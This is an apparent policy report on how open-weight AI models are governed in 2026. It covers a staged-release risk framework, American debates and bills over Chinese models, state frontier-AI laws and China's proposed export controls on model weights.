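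- **Enabling capability:** the abilities that make a particular harm possible, especially any that an attacker could not do without.
- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through secure networks or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

A model crosses a threshold when the danger from its environment, threats and capabilities exceeds what society can absorb. The framework relies on overall judgement rather than a formula, so whether a given model is acceptable could change from year to year.

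Tse and colleagues set the threshold lower for open release, partly because the developer cannot catch misuse afterwards. People may also run the model in places the developer never considered, and everyone gets access at the same time, from ordinary users with ready-made tools to groups with resources comparable to the developer's. Developers should therefore judge an open-weight model by the most a well-resourced group could get out of it, whereas they can judge a closed model by how it behaves with its safeguards in place.

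The developer then puts the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, it can publish the weights, because the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone maliciously fine-tunes the model. In the yellow zone, it has to add safeguards and restrict or stage the release. In the red zone, it suspends the release and evaluates the model again. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, platforms, defenders and authorities have to limit the damage.

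Suppose a developer decides, before testing a new model on simulated attacks against hospital networks, that a success rate below 15% is green, 15% to 50% is yellow, and above 50% is red. These thresholds are invented because the framework does not provide any.

| What the developer tests | Successful attacks | Zone |
|---|---|---|
| Its own service, with all safeguards on | 4% | Green |
| The weights after hostile fine-tuning | 35% | Yellow |
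| The same fine-tuned weights six months later | 11% | Green |

The developer can offer the service but should not yet publish the weights. It gives companies that make hospital software early access, and they use the model to find and repair flaws. After six months, 80% of hospitals have installed the repairs, and attacks on those hospitals succeed 5% of the time. Attacks on the others still succeed 35% of the time, so the average is

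0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 35% = 11%.

The model has not changed, but society has become more resilient on average, so the developer could now argue for publishing it. However, one hospital in five is as exposed as before, and attackers would look for those hospitals. A more cautious developer would keep the model in the yellow zone.

Tse and colleagues accept that people will reach different conclusions about the same model. This matters because the developer still makes the decision, chooses the limits and may profit from a green result. Z.AI, one such developer, helped write the framework.

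The framework recommends third-party audits for models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter measures for models well below them. That scale is relative, so an open-weight model could qualify for lighter measures because closed models had become more dangerous. Tse and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to review whether a series of releases has changed the appropriate threshold.

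The framework presents GLM-5.3 as a practical example of staged access. But its test for the green zone covers maliciously modified versions as well as the original, and Z.AI's model card reports no tests of such versions. The framework came out three months after GLM-5.3, so Z.AI did not break a published rule. Still, the case shows that a developer can go through the stages without publishing the evidence that would justify the last one.

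### Antitrust protection in exchange for scheduled releases

Z.AI chose the stages of its release itself and could have skipped them. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a legal bargain that would bind the companies that accept it. The institute, a conservative American think tank, is mainly concerned that developers around the world have come to rely on Chinese open-weight models.

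American antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors. The leading AI companies have asked Congress for a safe harbour, a legal protection that would let them work together against security threats, including attempts to distil their models. The institute proposes granting this protection only to companies that commit to releasing capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule. Each version would have to pass an independent risk evaluation before release.

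In the year to February 2026, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face and American ones for 36.5%. The institute attributes this partly to irregular American releases, since a company cannot plan a product around a model that may never come. It also notes that open-weight models need not be insecure. In CAISI's 2025 tests, gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. Regular American releases could therefore give businesses a more secure alternative, and competition among hosting companies would keep its price down.

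Under the bargain, independent evaluators would examine each model before publication, and researchers could then study American models that they can currently only query. Developers would still lose the ability to monitor or withdraw the models they published.

The schedule could also conflict with the safety test. If a company owed a release in June and its model failed in May, it would be under pressure to find a more lenient evaluator. But if the law let it postpone without limit, it could keep the protection and never publish anything. The institute acknowledges that a suitable model must be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to companies' intellectual property, and that few models may qualify. For example, an American model good enough to compete with GLM-5.3 might fail an evaluation because of its hacking ability.

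A safe harbour would let the largest AI companies coordinate, and their talks about security could turn into agreements on prices or on which customers to serve. Congress would therefore have to define carefully what the companies could discuss.

### If a rival publishes an equal model

One company's restraint achieves little if another soon publishes a model that can do the same things. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025. Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher on general benchmarks. They point out that these benchmarks differ from Anthropic's measures of danger, so R1 may not have been as dangerous as Opus 4.

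The lead in hacking ability among open-weight models changed quickly in the summer of 2026. GLM-5.2 was ahead in June, CAISI found Kimi K3 stronger in July, and GLM-5.3 overtook both in August. But GLM-5.3 led by a wide margin, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench to K3's 32.2%, according to Z.AI's own figures. If Z.AI had kept the weights private, attackers would not have had an equally capable open-weight model that month. The benefit of withholding them might not have lasted long, since Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro ten weeks after GLM-5.3.

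Closed developers can gain somewhat more time by withholding a model, but that time is shrinking. UK AISI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones on cyber tasks by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025. Fasano and colleagues likewise say that GLM-5.3 arrived about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

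A rival's release affects some options more than others. Researchers with structured access still learn how the model works, and the results of outside tests remain useful. A two-week stage loses its value only if the rival publishes within those two weeks. A long delay is much more vulnerable, and it may also send customers to the rival. Competitors could reduce this pressure by agreeing on common tests and waiting periods, and an antitrust exemption might make this legally safer. But an agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones.

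The objection is also weaker as a general rule than in a single case, because small increases in risk add up if every developer relies on it.

### Who gets through the gate

In any restricted release, someone must decide which applicants to trust. A large company or a well-known university can provide references, sign contracts and show that its computers are secure. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may be unable to do any of this, although a flaw in that program could be just as useful to attackers. AI developers may also favor friendly researchers over critics, which would make outside inspection less independent.

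Z.AI made a similar argument when it launched GLM-5.3. According to Baptista and Chen, it said that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed providers should not control those tools. Yet Z.AI also chose its own first partners. It announced a programme for others, Open Source Shield, which includes audits of selected open-source projects. Axios reports that maintainers can have a GLM model scan their code for flaws. The scans spare them from buying hardware but do not let them inspect the model or use it for other work.

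The disadvantage to people without access depends partly on how long the restriction lasts. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.AI's temporary restriction with the permanent registration requirement that OpenAI and Anthropic set for their models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Small teams waited only 11 days for GLM-5.3's weights, while an organisation that does not qualify for registration may never get access. But a short wait protects fewer people, because many organisations cannot test and install a patch in 11 days.

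An independent body could decide more fairly who gets access to a model. It could publish its criteria, explain its rejections, and reserve places for small teams and researchers from poorer countries. The developer would keep the weights and the logs but could no longer choose its own inspectors. Such a body would need staff who can judge security risks, funding that doesn't come from developers, and either the developers' consent or a law that requires them to accept its decisions.

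## The United States

The United States has no federal law that gives any body control over access to AI models, so such a body would need the developers' consent. The federal government lets developers decide whether to publish weights. Its reasons have changed since 2024, and officials have become much more worried about models from China.

### From "monitor" to "encourage"

In 2023 President Biden ordered a study of powerful models whose weights are widely available. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, completed the resulting report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. The report advised the government to watch for risks but not to restrict the models then available.

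NTIA found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restricting open weights. The Decoder's *U.S. government advised not to restrict open-source AI models for now* adds that a ban would stop researchers and regulators from gathering the evidence they lacked. NTIA proposed that the government keep collecting evidence, evaluate it and act on it, possibly by restricting some weights later. According to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA was also willing to compel audits and disclosures where appropriate, for both closed and open models.

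According to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), NTIA acknowledged that it had "relatively little insight" into future models. Its advice is therefore weak support for leaving the models of 2026 alone, since some of them can exploit known browser flaws, and better support for testing each new generation.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also supported open models, but mainly as a way to compete with China, whereas NTIA had treated openness as a risk to measure. The plan called for "leading open models founded on American values" on the grounds that such models could become global standards in business and research. It left the choice between open and closed release to the developer and told the government to create a supportive environment for open models. It also directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for censorship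 and security weaknesses.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on the security of advanced AI. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order told agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing or pre-clearance. On 12 June the government made Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which gave developers of closed models reason to doubt how voluntary oversight would be.

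### Why the testing framework leaves open weights out

The framework reportedly does not cover open-weight models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, attribute this to three unnamed people familiar with the policy. CNN's *Open vs. closed* reports the same from its own sources, who said the exclusion applied "at least for now". The White House had not published the framework when these reports appeared in early August and did not answer CNN's request for comment, so its reasons for the exclusion are uncertain.

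There is a reasonable case for the exclusion. The best closed models are usually the first to reach a dangerous ability, so testing them warns the government months before people can download a similar model. A voluntary American programme cannot make Moonshot or Z.AI take part, so extending it to open-weight models would mostly add paperwork for American developers, some of them small. The government can also test an open-weight model without the developer's help once the weights are released, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

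Testing an open-weight model after its release can no longer change the decision to publish it, whereas the developer of a closed model can still act on a bad result. Early testing is therefore more valuable for an open-weight model than for a closed model of the same ability.

The argument from capability is also getting weaker. In September, Anthropic found that Z.AI's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China cite this finding to conclude that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind the American frontier" in areas such as cybersecurity. The finding is good evidence that an open-weight model can now have the abilities that the framework is meant to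 catch, but poor evidence that the lag has shrunk much, since five months is not much less than six.

Excluding open-weight models makes sense for most of them but is hard to defend for the strongest few. The government could set the threshold by capability instead of openness, which would exempt small open-weight models but not those near the frontier. UK AISI and CAISI showed with Kimi K3 that testing before publication is practical.

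### Open weights and Chinese origin

The risks of open weights differ from the risks of Chinese origin, and a measure against one may do nothing about the other. Americans often treat "open-weight" and "Chinese" as the same thing in debates because the most popular open-weight models come from China.

| Concern | Does it come from open weights? | Does it come from the developer being Chinese? |
|---|---|---|
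| Criminals remove a model's safeguards | Yes | No, although American law has less hold over the developer |
| The developer receives customers' data | No, a private copy can prevent it | Yes, if customers use the developer's own service |
| The developer has planted a backdoor or a political slant | No, closed models can have these too | Partly, because the Chinese government may have influence over the developer |
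| Companies come to depend on a foreign supplier | Partly, because free weights encourage adoption, but old copies keep working | Yes |
| China's armed forces gain better AI | No, they can use models that nobody publishes | Yes |

In Anthropic's July 2026 statement, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, argues against a ban on Chinese open-weight models. His main fear is that authoritarian governments will build stronger AI than the United States has, whether or not they publish the weights. He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and he thinks open weights may increase that risk whatever country they come from. He argues that stopping American companies from using the Chinese models would address neither danger, because the people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

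His argument allows for narrower measures. A federal agency has good reason to avoid a model whose developer it distrusts, even if it runs the model on its own computers, because no one can rule out a backdoor. It could use an American open-weight model with less concern, though criminals could still strip the safeguards from either model.

In a June 2026 report, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), a Washington think tank, covers the Chinese state's direct use of AI and the spread of Chinese models abroad. CNAS wants officials to judge Chinese models by what they can do, and not only by how far they trail American ones. This is a sound principle for measuring danger, but it applies to American models as well.

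### Bans, disclosure and federal purchasing

In July 2026, after Kimi K3 came close to the best American models, officials considered restricting Chinese models. The White House preferred banning particular models to banning all of them, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, which cites the New York Times. In early August, administration officials told CNN that they were not preparing a ban.

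A targeted ban could stop American hosting companies from offering a model and American businesses from building on it. It would not remove copies that people already have, or stop attackers abroad. It could also make inspection harder. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, says in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that losing access to all Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". An exemption for researchers could reduce that harm if they did not have to wait months for permission.

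Officials have also considered penalties for distilling American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government could sanction Chinese companies found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation. Such sanctions would target how a company obtained its model's abilities, not whether it released the weights. Supporters of open models told Axios that treating distillation as theft could still lead to restrictions on independently developed models. This is a real risk if officials infer distillation only from a model's resemblance to an American one.

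By December, the government's strictest restrictions applied to its own systems. A Department of Homeland Security order, made public in October, excluded DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* and Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Such an order is easier to enforce than a general ban because agencies control their own computers, but they have to know what is running on them. In September, Reuters found that a federal website for searching proposed regulations was using a model from Alibaba, which the DeepSeek order would not cover.

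In November, three people told Reuters that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites. According to the report, carried by Hindustan Times, the aim was to discourage use of these models without imposing new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule.

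Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. The company says that it runs mostly American models, and that it runs its few Chinese open-weight ones only through approved providers in the United States. A simple notice that Airbnb "uses Chinese AI" would leave this out, and a customer might assume that her messages went to China. A more useful notice would identify the base model, who runs it and where, and what it is allowed to do. Applying the rule to every base model, including American ones, would also help people find out whether a product has inherited a known flaw.

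### The House committees' investigation

The two House committees published their joint report on 20 November, after a seven-month investigation. The committees examined where the models came from, how developers had trained them and how American companies obtained them, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). They requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

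The committees found that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones. In a November article summarising the figures, security writer Tom Uren (2026) says that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API. In August, 60% of the tokens that American customers sent through OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees warn that such data may greatly understate use, though OpenRouter's customers are not typical of the market.

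The committees compare Chinese AI with equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which spread through small American telephone networks because it was cheap. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison helps show how expensive delay can be, and the committees point out that a renamed derivative model is harder to find than a radio on a mast. Cursor's Composer 2, for example, was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The comparison is less useful for understanding dependence, because a company can keep running a downloaded model if relations with the supplier break down. It would lose future versions, however, and the committees note that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

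Uren finds the report vague about the dangers to companies that use the models. The report warns that ordinary tests may miss problems, which Uren says is probably true of any AI system. He points out that DoorDash already treats the models' outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and checks that nobody has altered the files. These are sensible precautions, although the file check cannot detect a backdoor that was there from the start. The report has a classified annex, so outsiders cannot judge all of the committees' evidence.

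The clearest attack in the committees' foreword took place in late September and early October, when criminals broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly using a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. Persuading Airbnb to abandon Qwen would not prevent an attack like that, but the committees also recommend sharing information about threats and strengthening defences, which might.

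Their 12 recommendations include banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and testing them systematically. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that they also want an AI bill of materials, a list of the models and other components in a product. This would help with one of the hardest parts of oversight, finding where a faulty model is in use. It would work best for honest suppliers, because a company that hides its base model can also leave it off the list.

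The committees also propose a national programme to build American open-weight models. The government would provide computing power and shared testing, which could happen before release, and would buy the resulting models for its own use. Developers would get lawful access to American frontier models for training, though Uren expects OpenAI and Anthropic to oppose this. The programme could give businesses an alternative whose origin they trust.

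Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. SpaceX, which develops the competing Grok models, had bought Cursor in August, so Cursor's statement is weak evidence of how other customers will respond.

### Bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed at least three bills that bear on these questions. Rep. Gabe Evans (2026) announced on 1 September that a House subcommittee had approved his Open-Source AI Leadership Act. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* (2026) covers a bill with the same purpose, which it lists as introduced on 27 August and at the committee stage. MeriTalk describes the other two, both from Rep. Josh Gottheimer.

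| Bill | What it would do | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Have the Commerce Department promote American open models and publish assessments of leading models from foreign adversaries | Approved by a subcommittee on 1 September, with the full House committee next |
| China FIREWALL Act | Bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies buying software that relies on them | Introduced on 1 October and sent to a House committee |
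| American AI Security Act | Require the National Security Agency (NSA) to review powerful models before release | Introduced on 10 November and sent to two House committees |

The American AI Security Act would change oversight the most. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment. The agency would have 30 days to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could extend the review by another 30. Developers could generally deploy the model only if they carried out the agency's recommendations, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

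When a developer plans to publish a model's weights, this review would be the last chance to make changes that reach every copy. The deadline protects developers from endless delay, but if an understaffed agency fell behind, a dangerous model could be released before its review was finished and stay in circulation permanently. The bill might need a stricter rule for open weights, such as requiring a completed review before release for models above a high danger level.

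Evans' bill would add to the public information about Chinese models, including their safeguards, accuracy and censorship, and would compare them with American open models. It defines a qualified open model partly by the nationality of its developer. Knowing that a model is American does little to show whether its safeguards would survive fine-tuning, so the same tests would be useful for Chinese and American models.

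### Who signed the July letter, and who did not

On 24 July 2026, technology companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published a letter urging policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026) argues that open weights increase competition, give customers control over their data, and let more people find and fix flaws. The signatories concede that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they reject prohibition because they think defenders need models as capable as those attackers have.

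The letter cites no studies for its claims about safety, and it relies partly on the imperfect comparison with open-source software. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) points out that the letter doesn't mention China, although Kimi K3 had prompted the debate. The signatories therefore argued for open weights in general without saying how they would treat a model from a developer that the government distrusts.

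Many of the signatories, like Nvidia, would profit from the policy they recommend. Microsoft and Google sell access to open-weight models through their cloud services, and DoorDash, another signatory, saves money by using Chinese models. The Decoder notes that many signatories want to limit the market power of OpenAI and Anthropic. The list also includes non-profit groups such as EleutherAI and Mozilla, and CrowdStrike, which sells protection against cyberattacks. The number of signatures adds little evidence for the arguments because many signatories have a commercial interest, though that interest does not make the arguments wrong.

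Anthropic did not sign the letter. Amodei says he agrees with it about competition and customer control, but does not agree that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable open and closed models, tighter controls on chip sales to China, and action against large-scale distillation.

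Anthropic has much to gain from limits on its cheaper rivals. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes the company as alone in defending a business model that OpenAI and Google also depend on. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, warns that scrutiny of open weights could become regulatory capture, in which large companies shape rules to keep out competitors. The tests Amodei proposes would apply to Anthropic too, but not to less capable models built by start-ups and universities. That makes capture less likely, though a rule requiring developers to control every copy of a model would in effect ban open release.

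OpenAI's position is less clear. On 22 July Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning officials about powerful open-weight models. A spokesperson said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework to test new models quickly. OpenAI signed the letter a few days later. According to The Decoder, the New York Times then reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models.

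If the report about lobbying is right, OpenAI could still defend both positions, because it publishes gpt-oss and can support open weights in general while opposing Chinese models that it believes copied its own. But the letter warns against restrictions that would stifle open models, so readers would reasonably take OpenAI's signature as opposition to the limits it was reportedly seeking. The report also conflicts with Amodei's statement that Anthropic has never advocated a ban, unless Anthropic was asking for something short of one. Neither company's requests are public, so outsiders can't check what they asked for.

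Meta has changed its position on open release more than once. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open source the path forward for AI and said Meta did not make its money by selling access to models. A year later he wrote that the company would need to be careful about what it released openly. In July 2026 Meta signed the letter, and its Muse Glimmer is now among the main American open-weight models. Releasing free weights suits a company that earns its money from advertising, because it weakens competitors that charge for access. Meta would have less reason to release weights if it built a model valuable enough to sell, which is a reason not to base public policy on one company's promise to keep releasing them.

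### What state laws require of an open-weight developer

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and has no general exemption for open weights. Publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it, because the law's definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to use, copy or modify. Developers must publish a report about a model by the time they release it. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their assessments of those risks.

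The law does not require developers to recall copies or, as the vetoed SB 1047 would have, to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. Many open-weight models also fall below its threshold for training computation. Training DeepSeek V3, for example, took about 3% of the calculations needed to reach it. Someone who downloaded a covered model and cheaply removed its refusals would not normally count as a frontier developer under the law.

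Covered developers also have to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days of discovering them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, places similar transparency duties on large frontier developers and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. The shorter deadline does little for incidents on private copies of open-weight models, because the developer has no logs from those copies and may hear about an incident only from a victim or a journalist.

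Massachusetts has considered going further. Axios reports that Anthropic endorsed a version of a bill that would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public results and civil penalties. OpenAI endorsed a version without these requirements. Repeated tests would be useful for open-weight models too, because new tools can make an old model more dangerous. However, the developer could not withdraw an open-weight model that failed.

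## China

American officials can restrict what people do with a Chinese model only after its developer has published the weights. China's government can act earlier, because the developers are under its jurisdiction. Until late 2026 it mainly encouraged them to publish. In October it proposed requiring a licence to export the core technology of the strongest models, including their weights. It also promised to grant the licence almost automatically to developers that release their models openly.

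### Why Chinese developers publish weights

A developer that publishes its weights gives up revenue, since anyone with the hardware can run the model without paying. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, argues that Chinese companies accepted this loss in return for trust, brand recognition and users around the world. A foreign business that knows nothing about a young Chinese company can still test the company's model on its own machines before relying on it.

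A shortage of chips gives Chinese developers another reason to publish their models' weights. American export controls keep the most advanced AI chips out of China, and a company that offers its model only as a service needs enough chips to answer every request. If it publishes the weights, hosting companies and customers abroad can run the model on their own chips. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement, in an attempt to recover some of the revenue lost by publishing.

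These reasons could weaken. A company with a leading model, a known name and enough chips has more to gain from selling access.

The state has encouraged open release as well. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an "AI Plus" plan that supports open-source AI communities and encourages universities to give students credit for open-source work. In a speech in July 2026, President Xi Jinping asked for AI to be both open and controllable. A government can have both with an online service, which many people can use while one company controls it, but having both is much harder with published weights.

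In its 2024 requirements for public AI services in China, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, told companies that build on another developer's foundation model to use only one registered with the authorities. Version 2.0 of the committee's nonbinding AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, also covers flaws that pass from a foundation model to the products built on it. The 2024 requirements let officials check companies that offer a model to the Chinese public, but they have no effect on copies running in other countries, such as Brazil.

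### The proposed export list

On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (MOFCOM, 2026). It proposed adding 40 technologies to a catalogue of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The ministries invited comments until 15 November.

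The measures would prohibit exports of six of the AI technologies and require a licence to export the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the American law firm Akin, describes the main entries.

| Proposed treatment | AI technologies |
|---|---|
| Prohibited | Models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as services |
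| Prohibited | Tools that write and disguise malicious code and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems |
| Prohibited | High-performance agents used in those same sensitive systems |
| Licence needed | Weights, source code and other core technology of the largest or most capable models |
| Licence needed | Models trained on "important data" and then offered as services |
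| Licence needed | AI-assisted searches for software flaws, and agents that plan tasks and use tools, above set levels of performance |
| Licence needed | Systems that detect AI-made images, video or sound with at least 98% accuracy and recall |
| Licence needed | Certain chip designs, and technology for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips |

"Important data" is a legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that a company may need a licence to send a model's weights abroad even if the data stays in China. The ministries would exempt a model if important data made up no more than 0.1% of its training data and it met other conditions, such as not reproducing the important data. They would also exempt a model if the important data was already lawfully public. Foreign users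 could not check whether a model qualified, because most developers do not publish their training data.

Some of the entries cover tools for overseeing AI. Systems that detect fake video help people avoid being deceived, and programs that find software flaws help defenders as well as attackers. A licence requirement could slow the export of both.

### Three thresholds for large models

A large model's core technology would need a licence if the model was trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, had at least two trillion weights, or had "world-leading" capability. Core technology includes the weights, important intermediate versions from training, source code, the architecture and methods for faster training or use. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the size threshold as applying to models trained on important data,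 but both law firms treat size and important data as separate tests.

The computing threshold matches the one in California's SB 53. ChinaTalk reported that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached it as of 20 October. The largest had used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a fifth of the threshold. Four Chinese models released since mid-2024 had at least two trillion weights, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B.

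A model can pass the size threshold and stay far below the computing threshold because many Chinese models use only a small part of their weights for each token. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion weights but, as its name indicates, uses about 95 billion at a time. Suppose Alibaba trained it on 40 trillion tokens, an invented figure. The usual estimate of training compute would be

6 × (95 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (40 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 2.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations.

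The model would exceed the size threshold by 20%, but its training would have used less than a quarter of the computing power set by the computing threshold. Alibaba would have to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

Size is a poor measure of danger, however. GLM-5.3 has far fewer weights than Kimi K3, yet in Z.AI's tests it was much better at exploiting browser flaws. A developer could also avoid the rule by keeping a model just under two trillion weights. But the rule will cover more models as they grow. In September, Alibaba said it planned to build models with 5 to 10 trillion weights.

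The capability threshold could apply to a model like GLM-5.3, because it depends on rankings. A model meets it by placing in the global top ten in public evaluations of its overall performance, specialised abilities, amount of use, safety, training efficiency or other qualities. The ministries do not say whose rankings count, and ChinaTalk notes that ranking organisations often disagree. DeepSeek's models have fewer than two trillion weights, but they might meet the threshold because so many people use them. A model could also need a licence because it ranks among the ten safest. Akin says that the requirement depends on a model's ranking at the time of export, so the same weights could start or stop needing a licence as rankings change.

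### Publishing weights, delivering them and selling a service

The ministries would exclude technology already public through open-source release or academic papers, so companies abroad could keep using the published weights of Kimi K3. In other cases, treatment depends on how the model reaches the foreign user. The ministry explained this in a Q&A reprinted in IT Home's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

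| How a licence-controlled model reaches a foreign user | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| The user calls it through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| The user runs a lightweight version on a phone or computer | Outside the controls |
| The developer runs it on its own cloud servers abroad | Licence needed, but automatic approval may be available |
| The developer delivers it to run on a customer's servers abroad | Licence needed |
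| The developer publishes new weights for everyone | Licence needed, but automatic approval may be available |
| The weights are already public | Outside the controls |

A company that delivered weights privately to one foreign hospital would therefore face a stricter procedure than a company that published the same weights. This makes little sense as a precaution against misuse, because the hospital can sign a contract and keep the files secure, while nobody can control who downloads a public release. It makes more sense if the government wants Chinese models to spread and wants to know about private transfers of technology.

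The rules for online services are also easier to explain as a way to protect technology than as a way to prevent misuse. Foreign users of a hosted model never receive its weights, so little of the technology leaves China, but an attacker could still misuse it.

### Registration before the rules are final

Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies. The requirement took effect on 16 October, including for exports already under way, and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. It covers selling the technology to a foreign party, licensing it for use abroad, and transferring ownership or control of it to a foreign party. The ministry can add other cases.

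The company gives the ministry information including the names of the exporter and recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected price. The company has to judge for itself whether its technology is on the list. ChinaTalk says the ministries had never introduced temporary registration along with a draft catalogue, and believes the government is collecting data to decide what to license.

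It is less clear what a developer must do before publishing weights for free. An open licence lets people abroad use the technology, which seems to be one of the cases that must be registered, but there is no single recipient and no price. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form has a space for exports made without a contract, which may be meant for open releases. According to Akin, it is still unsettled which activities companies must register. Moonshot promised to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, when the registration requirement was already in force. If the model is about as large as K3, Moonshot may have had to register before publishing the weights.

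The promise of automatic approval is not yet in force. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to treat it as an existing exemption.

The consultation ended as planned, and on 17 November the state newspaper Global Times defended the proposals in *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026). At the start of December, law firms were still describing them as a draft. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), posted on 1 December, told Korean companies that the final scope was undecided, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, also treated it as open. Both firms may have written their notes before the consultation closed, so the posting dates only suggest that the ministries had not finished.

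The ministry has moved faster on robots. According to UA.News' *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29* (2026), companies will need licences from December 29 to export certain robots and their software, including systems for training the AI models that control walking robots.

### Preventing misuse, protecting technology or gaining leverage

The Commerce Ministry says the AI controls are meant to keep the technology safe and under human control. It warns that criminals or other non-state groups could use AI to attack infrastructure, defence companies and government systems. The proposed ban on exporting tools that generate malicious code fits this explanation well. However, export controls do not restrict how people use AI inside China, and the Vapor Panda hackers, who used a DeepSeek model, were linked to China.

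More evidence suggests that the government wants to protect technology in which China is strong. *Keeping value chains at home*, from the German China-research institute MERICS, describes the catalogue as part of a civilian export-control system that protects domestic innovation and industry. China has separate rules for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The previous revision, translated in CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), added methods for making lithium-ion batteries, an industry China leads. The 2026 draft also covers advanced solar cells, which have nothing to do with AI misuse.

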